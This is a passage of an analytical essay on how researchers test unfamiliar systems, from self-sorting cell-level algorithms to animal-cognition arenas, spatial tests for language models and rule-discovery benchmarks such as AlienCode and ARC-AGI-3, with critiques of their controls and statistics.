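In selection sort, too, swapping a smaller number with a larger one further left lowers the number of inversions. But its cells can swap over any distance, so a better measure of how far the list is from sorted is the smallest number of such swaps needed to sort it. For 100 numbers, that is at most 99, and it averages about 95 for a shuffled list. Each swap either raises or lowers it by exactly one. Cell-level selection sort took about 1,095 swaps on average, so roughly 500 of them, nearly half, must have moved the list further from sorted.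 This is a lot of backtracking, yet selection sort is the one algorithm whose backtracking showed no clear relation to barriers. The conventional version never backtracks by this measure and finishes in a fraction of the swaps, which suggests that the cell-level version is wasting moves rather than using foresight.

Both ways of counting are valid, but a measure based on the moves a system can make better describes its distance from the goal, because it shows how much work remains. Testers who report a detour should at least state which measure they used.

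Zhang and colleagues also find it remarkable that the lists get sorted although no cell checks whether its last move worked and no rule contains a random choice. Undamaged bubble sort doesn't need such a check because each swap reduces the number of inversions by one. That number can't fall below zero, so the swapping has to stop, and it stops only when no neighbours are in the wrong order, which means the list is sorted.

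They call the cells' rules "open-loop", an engineering term for a process that runs without feedback. This seems to conflict with Levin's argument on the Lex Fridman Podcast that open-loop models can't reach the same goal by different means when circumstances change. The sorting lists seem more likely to be mislabeled as open-loop than to be a counterexample to his argument. A cell compares itself with other cells before each move, so the current state of the list guides what it does next. Most engineers would call that feedback, even though it is local.

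### Clustering in mixed lists

When each cell has its own rule, cells in the same list can follow different rules. Zhang and colleagues compare such a list to a chimera, an animal with cells from two or more genetic sources. They randomly gave each cell one of two or three rules, and all the mixed lists still sorted themselves completely. The number of swaps was between the numbers for the two single-rule versions.

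They then tracked where the cells with each rule were during the run. The aggregation value measures the share of neighbours that follow the same rule. With two rules, it starts at about 0.5 because the rules are distributed at random. It also ends there because the finished order depends only on the numbers, which are unrelated to the rules. In between, it rose. For comparison, they ran lists in which the two groups had different labels but the same rule.

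| Mixture | Highest value, different rules | Highest value, same rule | Share of the run completed at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bubble and selection | 0.72 | 0.65 | 42% |
| Bubble and insertion | 0.65 | 0.61 | 21% |
| Selection and insertion | 0.69 | 0.57 | 19% |

Lists with all three rules reached 0.62, for which the paper has no matching control.

The controls rose well above 0.5 by chance, since nothing in them could cause clustering. A list of 100 cells has 99 pairs of neighbours, and in the control each pair matches with a probability of about one half. The share of matches will often be five percentage points too high or too low by luck. It drifts up and down as the cells move and new neighbours meet, so over a thousand or more swaps its highest value will be well above 0.5.

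The 0.72 should therefore be compared with 0.65, not 0.5. That leaves clustering of 0.07, 0.04 and 0.12 to explain in the three mixtures, or about four to twelve of the 99 pairs. Each figure comes from 100 runs, so these differences are too large to be chance, but they are much smaller than they seem without the control. In the caption of their graph, Zhang and colleagues give a peak of 60% for the mixed lists and say the controls did not differ significantly from 50%. Those figures are easier to interpret, and presumably come from averaging all the runs at each moment, which cancels out chance peaks in individual runs.

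Zhang and colleagues first suspected that cells with the same rule clustered because some rules are faster than others. Cells with a faster rule reach the right region early and stand among other fast cells until the slow ones catch up and push in between them. To test this explanation, they used lists in which each number from 1 to 10 occurred ten times. Sorting such a list puts all the fives together but doesn't determine their order, so that order shows whether cells tend to group with others that follow the same rule.

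In the mixtures that contained selection sort, the clusters now lasted to the end of the run. None of the rules swaps two equal numbers, so fast fives that arrive early stay together. In the mixture of bubble and insertion sort, which need the same number of swaps, the aggregation value instead peaked 13% of the way through the run. Zhang and colleagues conclude that differences in speed can explain the clustering.

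Their figures for this experiment don't quite agree. They give the final values for the two lasting mixtures as 0.65 and 0.70 in one place, but elsewhere give maximum values of 0.69 and 0.71, reached at the very end. They also say that the final values exceed the highest ones from lists without repeated numbers. This is narrowly true of the mixture of selection and insertion, but the other mixture had reached 0.72 on those lists. They may have meant the averaged peak of 60%, which both final values do exceed.

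Differences in the total number of swaps also don't fully explain the clustering. Bubble and insertion sort take the same number of swaps, yet mixing them produced a clustering value of 0.65, against 0.61 in the control. The timing of the swaps probably accounts for the difference. An insertion cell near the right end has to wait until everything to its left is in order, while a bubble cell beside it can move at once. An experimenter could test this explanation by giving every cell the same rule but letting half of them move only every second turn. If speed is the cause, the slowed cells should cluster as well.

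Zhang and colleagues write that nobody could have predicted the clustering, since no cell has access to the name of its own rule or its neighbour's. That doesn't follow, because a cell's rule determines how it moves and so affects where it is halfway through the run. Similarly, a traffic engineer can predict from lorries' speeds that they will bunch together on a steep hill, although their drivers aren't looking for other lorries.

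They also suggest that the clustering may "aim for" a particular value, such as 0.69. The experiments they describe show only the value it reached without interference. By their own definition, a system has to reach a goal despite challenges, so to test this they would have to break up the clusters, or start a run with too many, and see whether the value returned to 0.69.

In the last set of mixtures, one rule sorted upwards and the other downwards. None of these lists became fully sorted. Upward sortedness rose from about 50% to 74% when bubble sort worked upwards against insertion sort. It fell to 42.5% when selection sort worked upwards against bubble sort, and to 38% when insertion sort worked upwards against selection sort. From these results, Zhang and colleagues rank bubble sort as the strongest rule and insertion sort as the weakest. They report only one assignment of directions for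 each pair. Repeating the runs with the directions swapped would show whether the ranking depends on the rule alone.

They predict from the mixed lists that a flatworm given stem cells from two species with different head shapes would have patches of tissue, each characteristic of one species, even if the cells had no chemical way to recognise their own kind. The lists are weak evidence for this, because their clusters depended on rules with different timing and mostly dissolved when the task forced their members apart.

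### Whether it is still the same algorithm

The sorting study reached a wide audience through Levin's interviews and drew criticism. Hall (2026), in *Reaction to Michael Levin Part 3*, a podcast episode whose title includes the words "Bait and Switch", disputes the claim that familiar algorithms do surprising things nobody had bothered to look for. A listener, vladiim, summarises the objection that persuaded him in *Has anyone critically examined Michael Levin's sorting algorithm claims?* He argues that once each number acts independently, the experimenter is studying a system of many interacting agents rather than the original algorithm. Such systems are well known to produce complicated patterns from simple rules. An example from 1970 is John Conway's Game of Life, in which squares on a grid switch on and off according to their neighbours.

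The charge of "bait and switch" is unfair if it means that Levin hides the change. The paper's abstract describes the change, and Levin explains in the Thoughtforms Life Podcast's *Mark Solms and Michael Levin discuss explicit and implicit behavioral drives* that he and his colleagues removed the central controller, which allowed them to mix algorithms. The scientific part of the objection is stronger, and it affects the two main results differently.

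Clustering did require the new design. A conventional program applies one algorithm to the whole list, so it had no clusters of algorithms for anyone to overlook. The result therefore applies to cell-level sorting and not to the textbook bubble sort. Delayed gratification, however, also occurred in the conventional versions. Anyone who had plotted the violations between neighbours during an ordinary bubble sort would have seen the count rise and fall. Hall's objection therefore fails for delayed gratification, but this is also the result that disappears for bubble and insertion sort when the tester counts inversions instead.

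Knowing from the Game of Life that simple rules often produce patterns isn't enough to predict which mixture will cluster most or whether the clusters will last, so a particular pattern can still be surprising. Levin doesn't appear to have answered Hall directly, but Zhang and colleagues had anticipated part of the criticism. They write that there is no magic in their results, that everything the lists do follows from the rules, and that people can explain such behaviour afterwards. But they argue that predicting and using it often takes concepts other than those in which the rules are written. Here the helpful concepts were inversions and speed. Inversions were in textbooks long before 2024. Speed could be described without any vocabulary of goals or preferences, although it took an experiment to prompt anyone to apply the concept here.

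They also acknowledge that they tested for only one behaviour unrelated to sorting, and that the lists may do other things nobody has thought to measure.

Zhang and colleagues published their code, so a replication would take little effort, but those that have appeared seem to be informal. *Context Completes the Rule* (2025), a programming notebook, sorts 20 numbers with a version of bubble sort that works on alternate pairs of neighbours. When some swaps are made to fail at random, the list still tends towards order, as expected, because a pair that misses its swap gets another chance on the next pass. The notebook doesn't measure delayed gratification or clustering. The rules in its mixed lists could not have clustered, because each rule belongs to a position and stays there when the numbers move. An unaffiliated web page, *Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, lets visitors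 watch cells sort themselves around a frozen one but gives no measurements.

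## Animal-cognition tests in virtual arenas

Comparative psychologists, who compare the abilities of different species, cannot question an animal or inspect how it works the way one can read a sorting program's code, so they have spent about a century learning to rule out explanations by experiment. *The Animal-AI Environment* (Beyret, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2019) lists three principles for such experiments: the animal already has the basic skills for the task, such as moving about, recognising shapes and wanting the food; success requires the ability under study; and no other cue, such as a smell in a maze, lets the animal succeed without it.

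A detour task places food inside a tube or behind a barrier, so that an animal can't reach it by heading straight for it. The experimenter first checks that the animal fetches food in the open. If it then keeps pushing against a transparent wall, it can evidently walk and wants the food, but it may not have noticed the wall. An opaque wall of the same shape removes that doubt, but the animal may then fail because it can't see the food.

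Object permanence is the understanding that things continue to exist when out of sight. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (Burden, Voudouris and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical test in which a reward rolls to the left and disappears behind a screen. An agent with object permanence might fail because it steers badly and runs out of time, while an agent without it might pass because in training it often got a reward by going forward a few steps and turning left.

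Rolling the reward to the right would defeat the habit of turning left, but not the strategy of going to where the reward was last visible. A test first designed for day-old chicks can defeat both. In the virtual version, the reward rolls away, the lights go out, and the reward bounces sideways behind a screen. When the lights come back on, the reward could be in only one place. An agent that heads for where it last saw the reward falls into lava.

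### The Animal-AI Environment

Beyret and colleagues built a virtual arena for animal-cognition tests and opened it to competitors as the Animal-AI Olympics. The agent is a sphere that can move forwards and backwards and turn. It receives images from one camera and a reading of its speed. Green and gold balls serve as food, while red balls and coloured patches of floor carry penalties. The tester can add ramps, boxes and walls, or turn off the lights by sending the agent black images.

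The battery had 300 configurations in ten categories: basic food retrieval, preferences, obstacles, avoidance, spatial reasoning, robustness, internal models, object permanence, numerosity and causal reasoning. Robustness tests changed how the arena looked but not how it worked, and internal-model tests made the agent navigate in the dark. The food-retrieval category was mainly a control for whether an agent went after food at all.

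Competitors could train their agents on any arrangement of the objects, but Beyret and colleagues kept the 300 test configurations secret until the competition ended. An agent that had practised on them might have memorized each solution. Beyret and colleagues also ran a small experiment that shows how much familiarity can help. They trained one agent on mazes with a 2 × 2 layout and another in arenas with an increasing number of randomly placed walls but no mazes, then tested both on four types of maze.

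| Test maze | Success after training on 2 × 2 mazes | Success after training on scattered walls |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 99% | 64% |
| 3 × 3 | 78% | 70% |
| Scrambled | 55% | 53% |
| Circular | 41% | 39% |

The first agent would have led by 35 points on a benchmark of 2 × 2 mazes, but it led by only two points on the circular maze. Beyret and colleagues also point out that when competitors choose both the learning method and the training arenas, nobody can tell which one made the winner better. Psychologists have the same difficulty with an animal whose upbringing they don't know.

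Halfway through the competition, the best entries scored around 40% across all the tests, while humans scored close to 100%. Nematode worms can pass some of the easiest tests, but only animals such as crows and chimpanzees pass the hardest. The four leading teams all used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. Their agents did fairly well at navigating and choosing between rewards, but much worse at object permanence and planning.

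An agent can fail a harder test because it lacks the ability being tested or because it steers poorly. Burden and colleagues later analysed 68 entrants on 69 of the simplest tasks, which only required finding a reward and going to it. The competition's winner, Trrrrr, succeeded in 99% of them, so poor steering would be an unlikely explanation if it failed to find a hidden ball. But 28 of the 68 entrants failed more than half of these simple tasks, so their failure to find a hidden ball would be almost no evidence about whether they understood object permanence.

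### Separating one ability from another

Burden and colleagues developed a method for such cases, which they call a measurement layout. It is a diagram that connects the demands of each task, such as the distance to the reward, with the agent's abilities, and has an equation for each connection. Together the equations give the chance of success on any task. A Bayesian calculation then estimates the agent's abilities from its results. Every level of an ability starts out about equally plausible, and the calculation gives more weight to the levels that best account for the observed successes and failures. Most statistical methods for measuring abilities compare many test-takers, but this one needs only the results of the agent under study.

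Suppose an agent must choose between three ramps, one of which leads to a hidden reward, and reaches the reward in 30% of trials. It might always choose the right ramp but fall off or run out of time in 70% of trials. Or it might choose a ramp at random and reach the end of it in 90% of trials, which also gives $0.9 \times \tfrac{1}{3} = 0.3$. If the tester records only successes, more trials of the same kind won't show which explanation is right.

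Trials with the reward in plain view can distinguish the poor navigator from the good one, because they don't require object permanence. The poor navigator should again succeed in 30% of them, but the good navigator should now succeed in 90%. Nine successes in ten such trials are about 2,800 times as probable for the good navigator as for the poor one. That result would indicate that the agent navigates well and was choosing ramps at random when the reward was hidden.

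Burden and colleagues included 521 tests of basic skills, namely moving towards a reward, avoiding lava and using ramps. In the example, the good navigator should pass about 469 of them and the poor one about 156. Ten trials would be enough to tell these two apart. But real agents can be good on flat ground and bad on ramps, or miss small rewards, so the tester has to vary each demand separately. Only 586 of the battery's 2,188 arrangements required object permanence. The rest were controls, including versions of the same tasks with transparent objects or with holes too shallow to hide the reward.

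For the 69 simple tasks, the layout is small enough to write out. If the reward is straight ahead, the chance of success is

$$P = (1-\alpha)\,\sigma(n-d)\,\sigma(v-s) + \alpha\nu,$$

where $n$ is the agent's navigation ability, $d$ the distance to the reward, $v$ its visual ability and $s$ a number that is higher for smaller rewards. The noise level $\alpha$ mixes in a constant $\nu$ to cover unexplained successes and failures. The layout multiplies the two curves because good steering is useless to an agent that can't detect the reward, and good vision is useless to one that can't move. A reward behind the agent counts as half as far away again, and a further term allows for a preference for turning left or right.

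The equation as printed seems to lack a factor that makes the curves steeper. Visual ability can't exceed 1.9, so the visual curve never rises above 0.87, yet several entrants succeeded in 99% of the tasks. The individual profiles are also rough, since each rests on only 69 results. Burden and colleagues attribute the low score of an entrant called Thursday partly to a strong preference for the right. They estimate that preference at 1.14, with a standard deviation of 0.76, not much smaller than the 1.0 the calculation started from. Even so, for agents that succeeded in 20% to 70% of tasks, the profiles predicted the results of held-out tasks better than the overall success rate did.

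To test whether the method identifies the right abilities, the researchers split into two teams. One team invented 30 artificial agents with known strengths and weaknesses and simulated their results on the object-permanence battery. The other team saw only the results and used a layout with seven abilities to infer each agent's strengths and weaknesses. It described about 75% of the agents correctly and was especially good at identifying those that had object permanence but one specific weakness, such as difficulty with lava.

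It missed the "fraudsters", two agents that always went to the place where the reward had last been in view. Their inferred object permanence was as high as a perfect agent's. The chick task would have exposed them, but only 36 of the 2,188 arrangements used it to test object permanence, so an agent could fail all 36 and still succeed in more than 98% of the battery. The tester has to know which few trials are more informative here than hundreds of others.

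The method also misdiagnosed an agent whose object permanence worked only in tasks with three hiding places. The layout did not include the type of task, so the method attributed the agent's failures to a general lack of object permanence and trouble with platforms. A measurement layout can separate the abilities it includes, but it attributes the effects of anything left out to those abilities. It is therefore much better for testing an ability that researchers already suspect than for discovering a new one.

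### Worlds that training could not produce

*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) describes agents that Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues at DeepMind trained in XLand, a program that generates three-dimensional worlds and games to play in them. The goals combine simple relations, such as holding a purple ball while standing near a yellow one. The agent whose behaviour the paper describes had played about 700,000 games. The researchers then gave it 42 handmade tasks that they had kept out of training, some of which the generator could rarely or never produce.

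In one of these worlds, the agent's goal was to get near a purple pyramid on an upper floor, but no ramp led there. The generator had always made every floor accessible, so the agent had never faced this problem. It moved around and began throwing objects. After about five seconds, a slab landed with one end on the upper floor. The agent froze the slab with a gadget it carried and walked up it.

This looks like toolmaking, but Stooke and colleagues also suggest a simpler explanation, that the agent tends to move objects around whenever it makes no progress. A tester could compare matched worlds with and without a ramp. If the agent throws objects just as often when a ramp is available, the slab probably landed in a useful place by luck. But the agent still used the slab once it had landed, which random throwing doesn't explain.

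The agent failed at some tasks, such as building several ramps to climb several floors. In another world, it fell into a chasm that it could have crossed by building a ramp, and got stuck. It could escape from anywhere in its training worlds. In another task, the other player followed the agent, which only had to lead it to a certain floor. The agent never did so until Stooke and colleagues trained it on that task for about 30 minutes. *The Master Key Hypothesis* would count this as an absent ability rather than a latent one, because it took more training to produce. But an agent trained from scratch on such tasks for the same time usually got no reward, so the earlier training must have supplied much of what the new task needed.

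In their most carefully controlled test, Stooke and colleagues changed the agent's goal partway through 500 games. In training, the goal had stayed the same throughout each game. For comparison, they also reset the agent's internal state at the moment of the change, as if a new game had started. The agent scored almost the same either way, so whatever it had stored while pursuing the old goal did little to lower its score. This result is less striking than the ramp one, but it has fewer possible explanations.

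### Spatial tests for language models

Language models mostly learn from text and images that people have collected, without moving through any space. In *Does Spatial Cognition Emerge in Frontier Models?* (2024), Ramakrishnan, Wijmans and colleagues tested them with SPACE, a set of 15 tasks from research on humans and other animals. In some tasks, a model received a video of a walk through a building-like environment and then had to point towards landmarks, pick the right map or find a shortcut. From first-person images, GPT-4o chose the right direction in 32% of cases, compared with 25% for guessing and 83% for people.

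The researchers gave most tasks both as pictures and as grids of text characters. For some tasks, the two versions match closely, so each serves as a control for the other. The results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the strongest models at the time, included the following.

| Task | Pictures | Text | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling the order in which blocks lit up | 56.5% | 97.5% | 25% |
| Adding two patterns of dots | 48.0% | 91.5% | 25% |
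| Imagining the view from another position | 21.8% | 50.0% | 25% |
| Finding the way through a maze | 2.2% | 10.0% | 0% |

The text scores show that the model could keep track of a sequence of positions, so its poor recall of the lit blocks in pictures must have had some other cause. Ramakrishnan and colleagues report that models understood the inputs well enough to do non-spatial tasks with them, but a model may recognise blue blocks in a picture and still locate them imprecisely. In the maze, the model failed in both formats, so poor visual perception is unlikely to explain the whole failure. These models are long out of date, and their scores are weak evidence about current ones, but the comparison between formats would work for any model.

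In *MetaSpace*, Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) examined agents built on newer models that process both images and text. They worried that agents can complete a task despite spatial errors. An agent might take three steps where two would do, or a 1.7-metre-tall agent might misjudge a two-metre door as 1.8 metres high and still fit through it. MetaSpace therefore checks whether an agent's judgements during the task are consistent with one another, rather than whether it completes the task.

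The method comes from software testing. A programmer may not know the sine of an arbitrary number, but $\sin(x)$ and $\sin(\pi - x)$ must be equal, so a program that gives different values has an error. MetaSpace takes records of agents at work and changes the input in ways that should change the answer predictably. If an agent judges that the lamp is east of the table, it should judge that the table is west of the lamp. If the table is also east of the door, the lamp must be east of the door. Other rules concern distances (no side of a triangle can be longer than the other two together) and apparent size (objects look smaller when they are farther away). A logic program searches the agent's answers for contradictions.

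Xu and colleagues ran 30,300 test cases on six agents in three kinds of setting and found 90,422 errors. If every agent faced every case, they erred about half the time. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the agents' average scores ranged from 0.44 to 0.52, while people scored 0.96. No agent reached 0.38 on questions about direction, but most scores for sizes and distances were above 0.5. Asking the models to reason step by step helped little. Including a map of their surroundings in the prompt looked more promising in preliminary trials, so the low scores may partly reflect how the testers posed the questions.

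A tester can use this method without an answer key, which helps when the tester doesn't know the space well either. But consistent answers can still be wrong. An agent that swapped east and west everywhere would satisfy the rules about the lamp, the table and the door without contradiction. The low scores are therefore good evidence of a problem, but a high score would still need to be checked against the real layout.

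### Animal assumptions

Tests designed for animals may rely on assumptions about reward, body and perception that don't hold for machines. A crow that ignores food is probably full or frightened, but an AI agent that ignores a green ball may never have been rewarded for touching one. An agent may also be unable to get up a ramp, whereas a chick can already walk when the experiment begins.

Animal researchers also rely on the order in which abilities develop. *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues, 2026) argues that people first learn how the world works by acting in it and then attach language to that knowledge. Most current AI systems for physical tasks start from language and add other abilities later. A psychologist who has watched an ape solve a hard puzzle can reasonably assume that the ape can also find food behind a box,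 but this assumption isn't safe for a language model that solves hard puzzles. Ramakrishnan and colleagues note that no known animal combines such advanced skills with such poor spatial ones.

Nematodes pass some of the easy Animal-AI tests, but according to Pezzulo and colleagues, a largely built-in system for sequencing movements, rather than a detailed model of its surroundings, can explain most of the activity in a nematode's nervous system. An agent that passes the same test has therefore shown little about how it represents the arena.

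Control tasks answer much of this objection. The food-retrieval tests show whether the food works as a reward, the basic-skill tests show whether the agent can use ramps, and the text versions of SPACE show whether the difficulty comes from the images. But each control checks only an assumption that somebody has already noticed.

A memory test can rest on an unnoticed assumption about how memory fails. Burden and colleagues measure memory by how many seconds a reward can stay hidden before the agent loses track of it. That makes sense for an animal whose memory fades, but a language model controlling an agent may still have every earlier image in its input, including the one that shows the ball rolling behind the screen. A longer wait might then make no difference, while many similar images in between might confuse it badly. Transparent screens wouldn't reveal this, because the agent could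 pass those trials too. The tester would have to vary the waiting time and the number of intervening images separately.

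## Worlds whose rules the system must discover

Even if testers keep the layout of a virtual arena secret, balls still roll there and walls still block the way, so an agent can learn much of what it needs in training. To test whether a system can work out how an unfamiliar world behaves, testers must also change the rules. The rules must be new to the system so that it cannot answer from memory, but testers must know them to mark the answers.

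Few tasks have answers that are both easy to check and absent from the training data. A mathematics exam problem has a known answer, but a language model may have read it during training. A new hypothesis about a disease won't be in the training data, but checking it may take years of laboratory work. *ExplorationBench* (Ming Zhang, Zhenghao Xiang and colleagues, September 2026) tries to meet both conditions with two small artificial worlds written as computer programs. The tester can check any answer exactly by running the program. The rules contradict both ordinary expectations and the manual that comes with each world, so a system that relies on what it already knows will often be wrong.

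### A programming language with a false manual

AlienCode is a small programming language with 31 rules to discover. The command SHATTER, for example, multiplies. PLUCK picks an item from a list and counts positions from one, although they start at zero according to the manual. No command adds two numbers, so programs have to compute sums using other operations. The manual describes some rules correctly, so assuming that all of it is false doesn't help.

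Another rule combines each whole number in a program with 27 using an operation called XOR ("exclusive or"). XOR compares two numbers in binary, digit by digit, and gives 1 where the digits differ and 0 where they match. The command EMIT(100), which would otherwise print 100, therefore prints 127.

| | 64 | 32 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
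| 27 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| XOR = 127 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Adding 27 to 100 gives 127, the same result as the language's actual rule, because the two numbers have no 1s in the same binary column, so nothing carries. Someone who sees 100 come out as 127 might well conclude that the language adds 27. The worked examples that every system receives include a 32 that comes out as 59, which also fits both rules. To tell the rules apart, a system has to choose a probe for which they give different results.

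| Probe | Output if the language adds 27 | Output if it applies XOR with 27 |
|---|---|---|
| EMIT(0) | 27 | 27 |
| EMIT(1) | 28 | 26 |
| EMIT(27) | 54 | 0 |
| EMIT(127) | 154 | 100 |

EMIT(1) reveals the operation, and so does EMIT(127), since a second XOR with 27 restores the original number. EMIT(0) seems like the natural choice because it prints the hidden number, but it doesn't show which operation is used.

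A system that has worked all this out can still go wrong, because inside a function (a named piece of a program that other parts can call), numbers are XORed with 53 instead of 27, so a 9 becomes 60. Probes outside functions don't reveal this, and 69 of the 70 test tasks depend on it.

The other world, AlienLogic, uses formal proofs, in which each step must follow from earlier ones by a permitted rule. It has 24 altered rules, one of which allows a proof to cite each premise only once. In ordinary logic, a proof can reach a contradiction from the premise "p and not p" by citing it once to get "p" and again to get "not p", but this rule forbids the second citation. Some theorems in the test have no proof under the altered rules, and a system gets credit for them only if it declines to prove them.

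### What exploration adds

Each system starts with the false manual and some worked examples, ten in AlienCode and eight in AlienLogic. It then has four rounds to submit its own programs or proofs and see the results, with up to 12 submissions a round. Before the first round and after every round, the researchers copy the conversation, switch off the tools in the copy, and ask the system there to state the rules it has found and to solve 70 held-out tasks, three times each. They then discard the copy so that the system can't learn from the test.

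The researchers ran ten systems three times in each world. In AlienCode, no run scored above 15.7% before exploration. After four rounds of exploration, the best run reached 89.0%, and seven of the ten systems had a run above 60%. This gain might have come from extra time to think, or from seeing any experimental results, even those of poorly chosen experiments. They therefore added control conditions.

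| Condition | What the system receives | Score in AlienCode |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration | Results of probes it chooses itself | Median 67.4% (best of three runs) |
| Replay | Results of the probes from its own best run | Median 41.2% |
| Fixed probes | Results of a preset series, the same for every system | Median 5.7% |
| No feedback | The same number of turns, but no results | 0.5% to 11.0% |

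Thinking time evidently isn't the explanation. In the condition without feedback, the model Kimi K3 stated 16 rules correctly after the worked examples but only one after four more rounds of thinking, because it had rejected explanations that were right.

Nine of the ten systems did worse when the researchers gave them the probes from their own best run. Because the evidence was the same, the researchers attribute the difference to designing the experiments. This is plausible, since a result means more to someone who had a particular question in mind, but they compared the best of three runs with a single replay. With each system's average run instead, the median over the ten systems is 43.0%, barely above the 41.2% for replays. A single replay is also a noisy measurement. Hy4 preview went through the same probes three times and ended at 47.1%, 10.0% and 46.7%.

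The replays used the best run's probes but did no better than an average run, so choosing one's own probes may well help. It's hard to say how much. In AlienLogic, systems did about equally well with their own probes and with replays.

### One missed rule

In AlienCode, the same system's final results differed by up to 73.3 percentage points between runs. The table shows six of the ten systems. Its last column shows how well each one did when the researchers gave it all the rules at the start and it did no exploring.

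| System | Best run | Mean of three | Worst run | Told the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 89.0% | 73.5% | 49.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.1% | 79.5% | 73.8% | 69.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 79.0% | 39.7% | 6.2% | 79.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 79.0% | 38.7% | 5.7% | 53.8% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 65.7% | 64.0% | 61.4% | 42.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 12.9% | 7.3% | 2.4% | 39.0% |

The researchers rank systems by their best run, which puts Qwen3.8-Max sixth. Ranking by the mean across runs would move it up to third and drop Kimi K3 from joint third to seventh. The best run is a better measure of what a system can be brought to do, but a user making a single attempt should base expectations on the mean.

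In its worst run, Kimi K3 stated 22 of the 31 rules correctly but solved only 5.7% of the tasks. One task was to write a function that returns the last item of a list. PLUCK counts list positions from one, and position 0 wraps round to the last item, so the function needs a 0. The 0 has to be written as a different number, and Kimi K3 wrote 27, which becomes 0 outside a function but 46 inside one. The program failed because the list had no position 46. The right number was 53. Kimi K3 had stated the rule about functions correctly before its first probe, but then dropped it.

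Almost every task depends on this rule, so getting it wrong can ruin an otherwise good run. Two other rules, PLUCK's and a similar one for cutting out part of a list, together affect 51 of the 70 tasks. Scores therefore vary much more between runs than the number of rules each run got right.

Systems also differ in how well they use what they have found, so asking a system what it has learned is a poor substitute for testing it. Systems solved 73.4% of tasks when they had correctly stated every rule the task needed, and still solved 34.6% when at least one of the rules was missing or wrong. In its best run, Kimi K3 reached 81.0% before it had stated the function rule that nearly all the tasks require.

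The hard part of AlienLogic is finding the rules, whereas in AlienCode even systems that know the rules make many mistakes. Systems that received all of AlienLogic's rules at the start scored between 95.7% and 100%, but none of them scored above 81.0% by exploring. Exploration can also make a system's answers worse. Gemini 3.8 Flash at first correctly declined to prove one of the unprovable theorems. It then discovered that copying a premise gets around the one-use limit, which is true only of simple premises. It copied a compound premise, and from then on it gave invalid proofs of that theorem.

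The rankings of the ten systems in the two worlds have a correlation of only 0.35, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. The researchers conclude that a system's ability to explore varies with the setting. This may be true, but ten systems are too few to distinguish a correlation of 0.35 from zero or from a fairly strong one. Eight of the ten scored within about seven points of one another in AlienLogic, where runs of a single system can differ by more than 20 points, so their order might well change if someone repeated the experiment.

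### Games without instructions

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs competitions for AI systems, released 135 small games in which the player must discover the goal as well as the rules. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes them in detail. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or select a cell. The game changes only when the player acts. A model learns from its prompt that it is playing a game and should win, but not what counts as winning. In one game, the player has to get through a maze with guards and moving patrols.

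The designers use only ideas they expect everyone to have, such as that objects persist and collide, that shapes can be symmetrical, and that some things pursue goals. The games contain no letters, digits or conventions such as green for "go". To check that two games are different enough, the designers write a program to solve each one and a third to solve both. If the third is at least 50% shorter than the other two combined, the games are too similar. Two games that each take 400 lines to solve would fail if a single 400-line program could solve both. This test compares the games only with each other, so whether they resemble something in a model's training data remains a matter of judgement.

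Every game begins with an easy level that teaches the basic idea. The designers test each game with programs that press keys at random for up to a million moves, and reject it if any program completes a later level. Then about ten members of the public try the game once, without instructions. The foundation keeps it only if at least two of them finish every level.

The score depends on the number of moves. If the median successful person finishes a level in $h$ moves and the system takes $a$, the system's score for that level is

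$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2,$$

with a cap slightly above 1. A system that needs twice as many moves as the person gets 25%. Official runs stop at five times the human number, so the least a system can get for a completed level is 4%. The second level counts twice as much as the first, the third three times as much, and so on. In a game with six levels, the first is worth one part in 21. A model that finished only the first level of every such game, at human efficiency, would score 4.8%.

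At release, the best model was Claude Opus 4.6 with 0.50%, so it rarely got even that far. According to the foundation, humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two people finished each one. This figure is not on the same scale as the model's score. In ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, the counts for the 25 public games add up to 145 complete solutions in 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried one of these games finished it, but only two of 14 finished another. The public games are also the easier ones. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) applied the scoring rule to the human records and found that the average tester scored about 48%.

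momom2, in *momom2's shortform*, calls the contrast between 100% and less than 1% "basically p-hacking", because the foundation chose the games and the measure so that people would do well. It is reasonable to choose games that people can solve if the aim is to find what machines still lack, and by any measure the early models did far worse than people. But the headline figures do make the gap look larger than it was. Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, for example, writes that humans reliably score above 90%, which the counts contradict.

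### From half a percent to 62.7

The models caught up within six months. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, according to Alberto. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September. All these scores come from the games that outsiders can't see.

No model is likely to have memorised the hidden games, but developers could have trained later models on similar ones. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public, and that the model's lead was smaller on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. In one Witness game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move. In another, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than its predecessor,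 Opus 4.8. Ning considers this pattern typical of a system that has trained on the genre, though his results can't show what Anthropic trained it on.

Something similar seems to have happened to the foundation's earlier puzzles, in which numbers stand for coloured cells. During a test, a Gemini model translated the numbers into the correct colours, although the prompt neither explained the code nor named the puzzles. A test can therefore lose some of its novelty once developers know what kind of world to expect, even if the tester keeps every answer secret. AlienCode may lose novelty in the same way, because a model that has seen one language with disguised numbers will probably look for them in the next.

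### The same model in two harnesses

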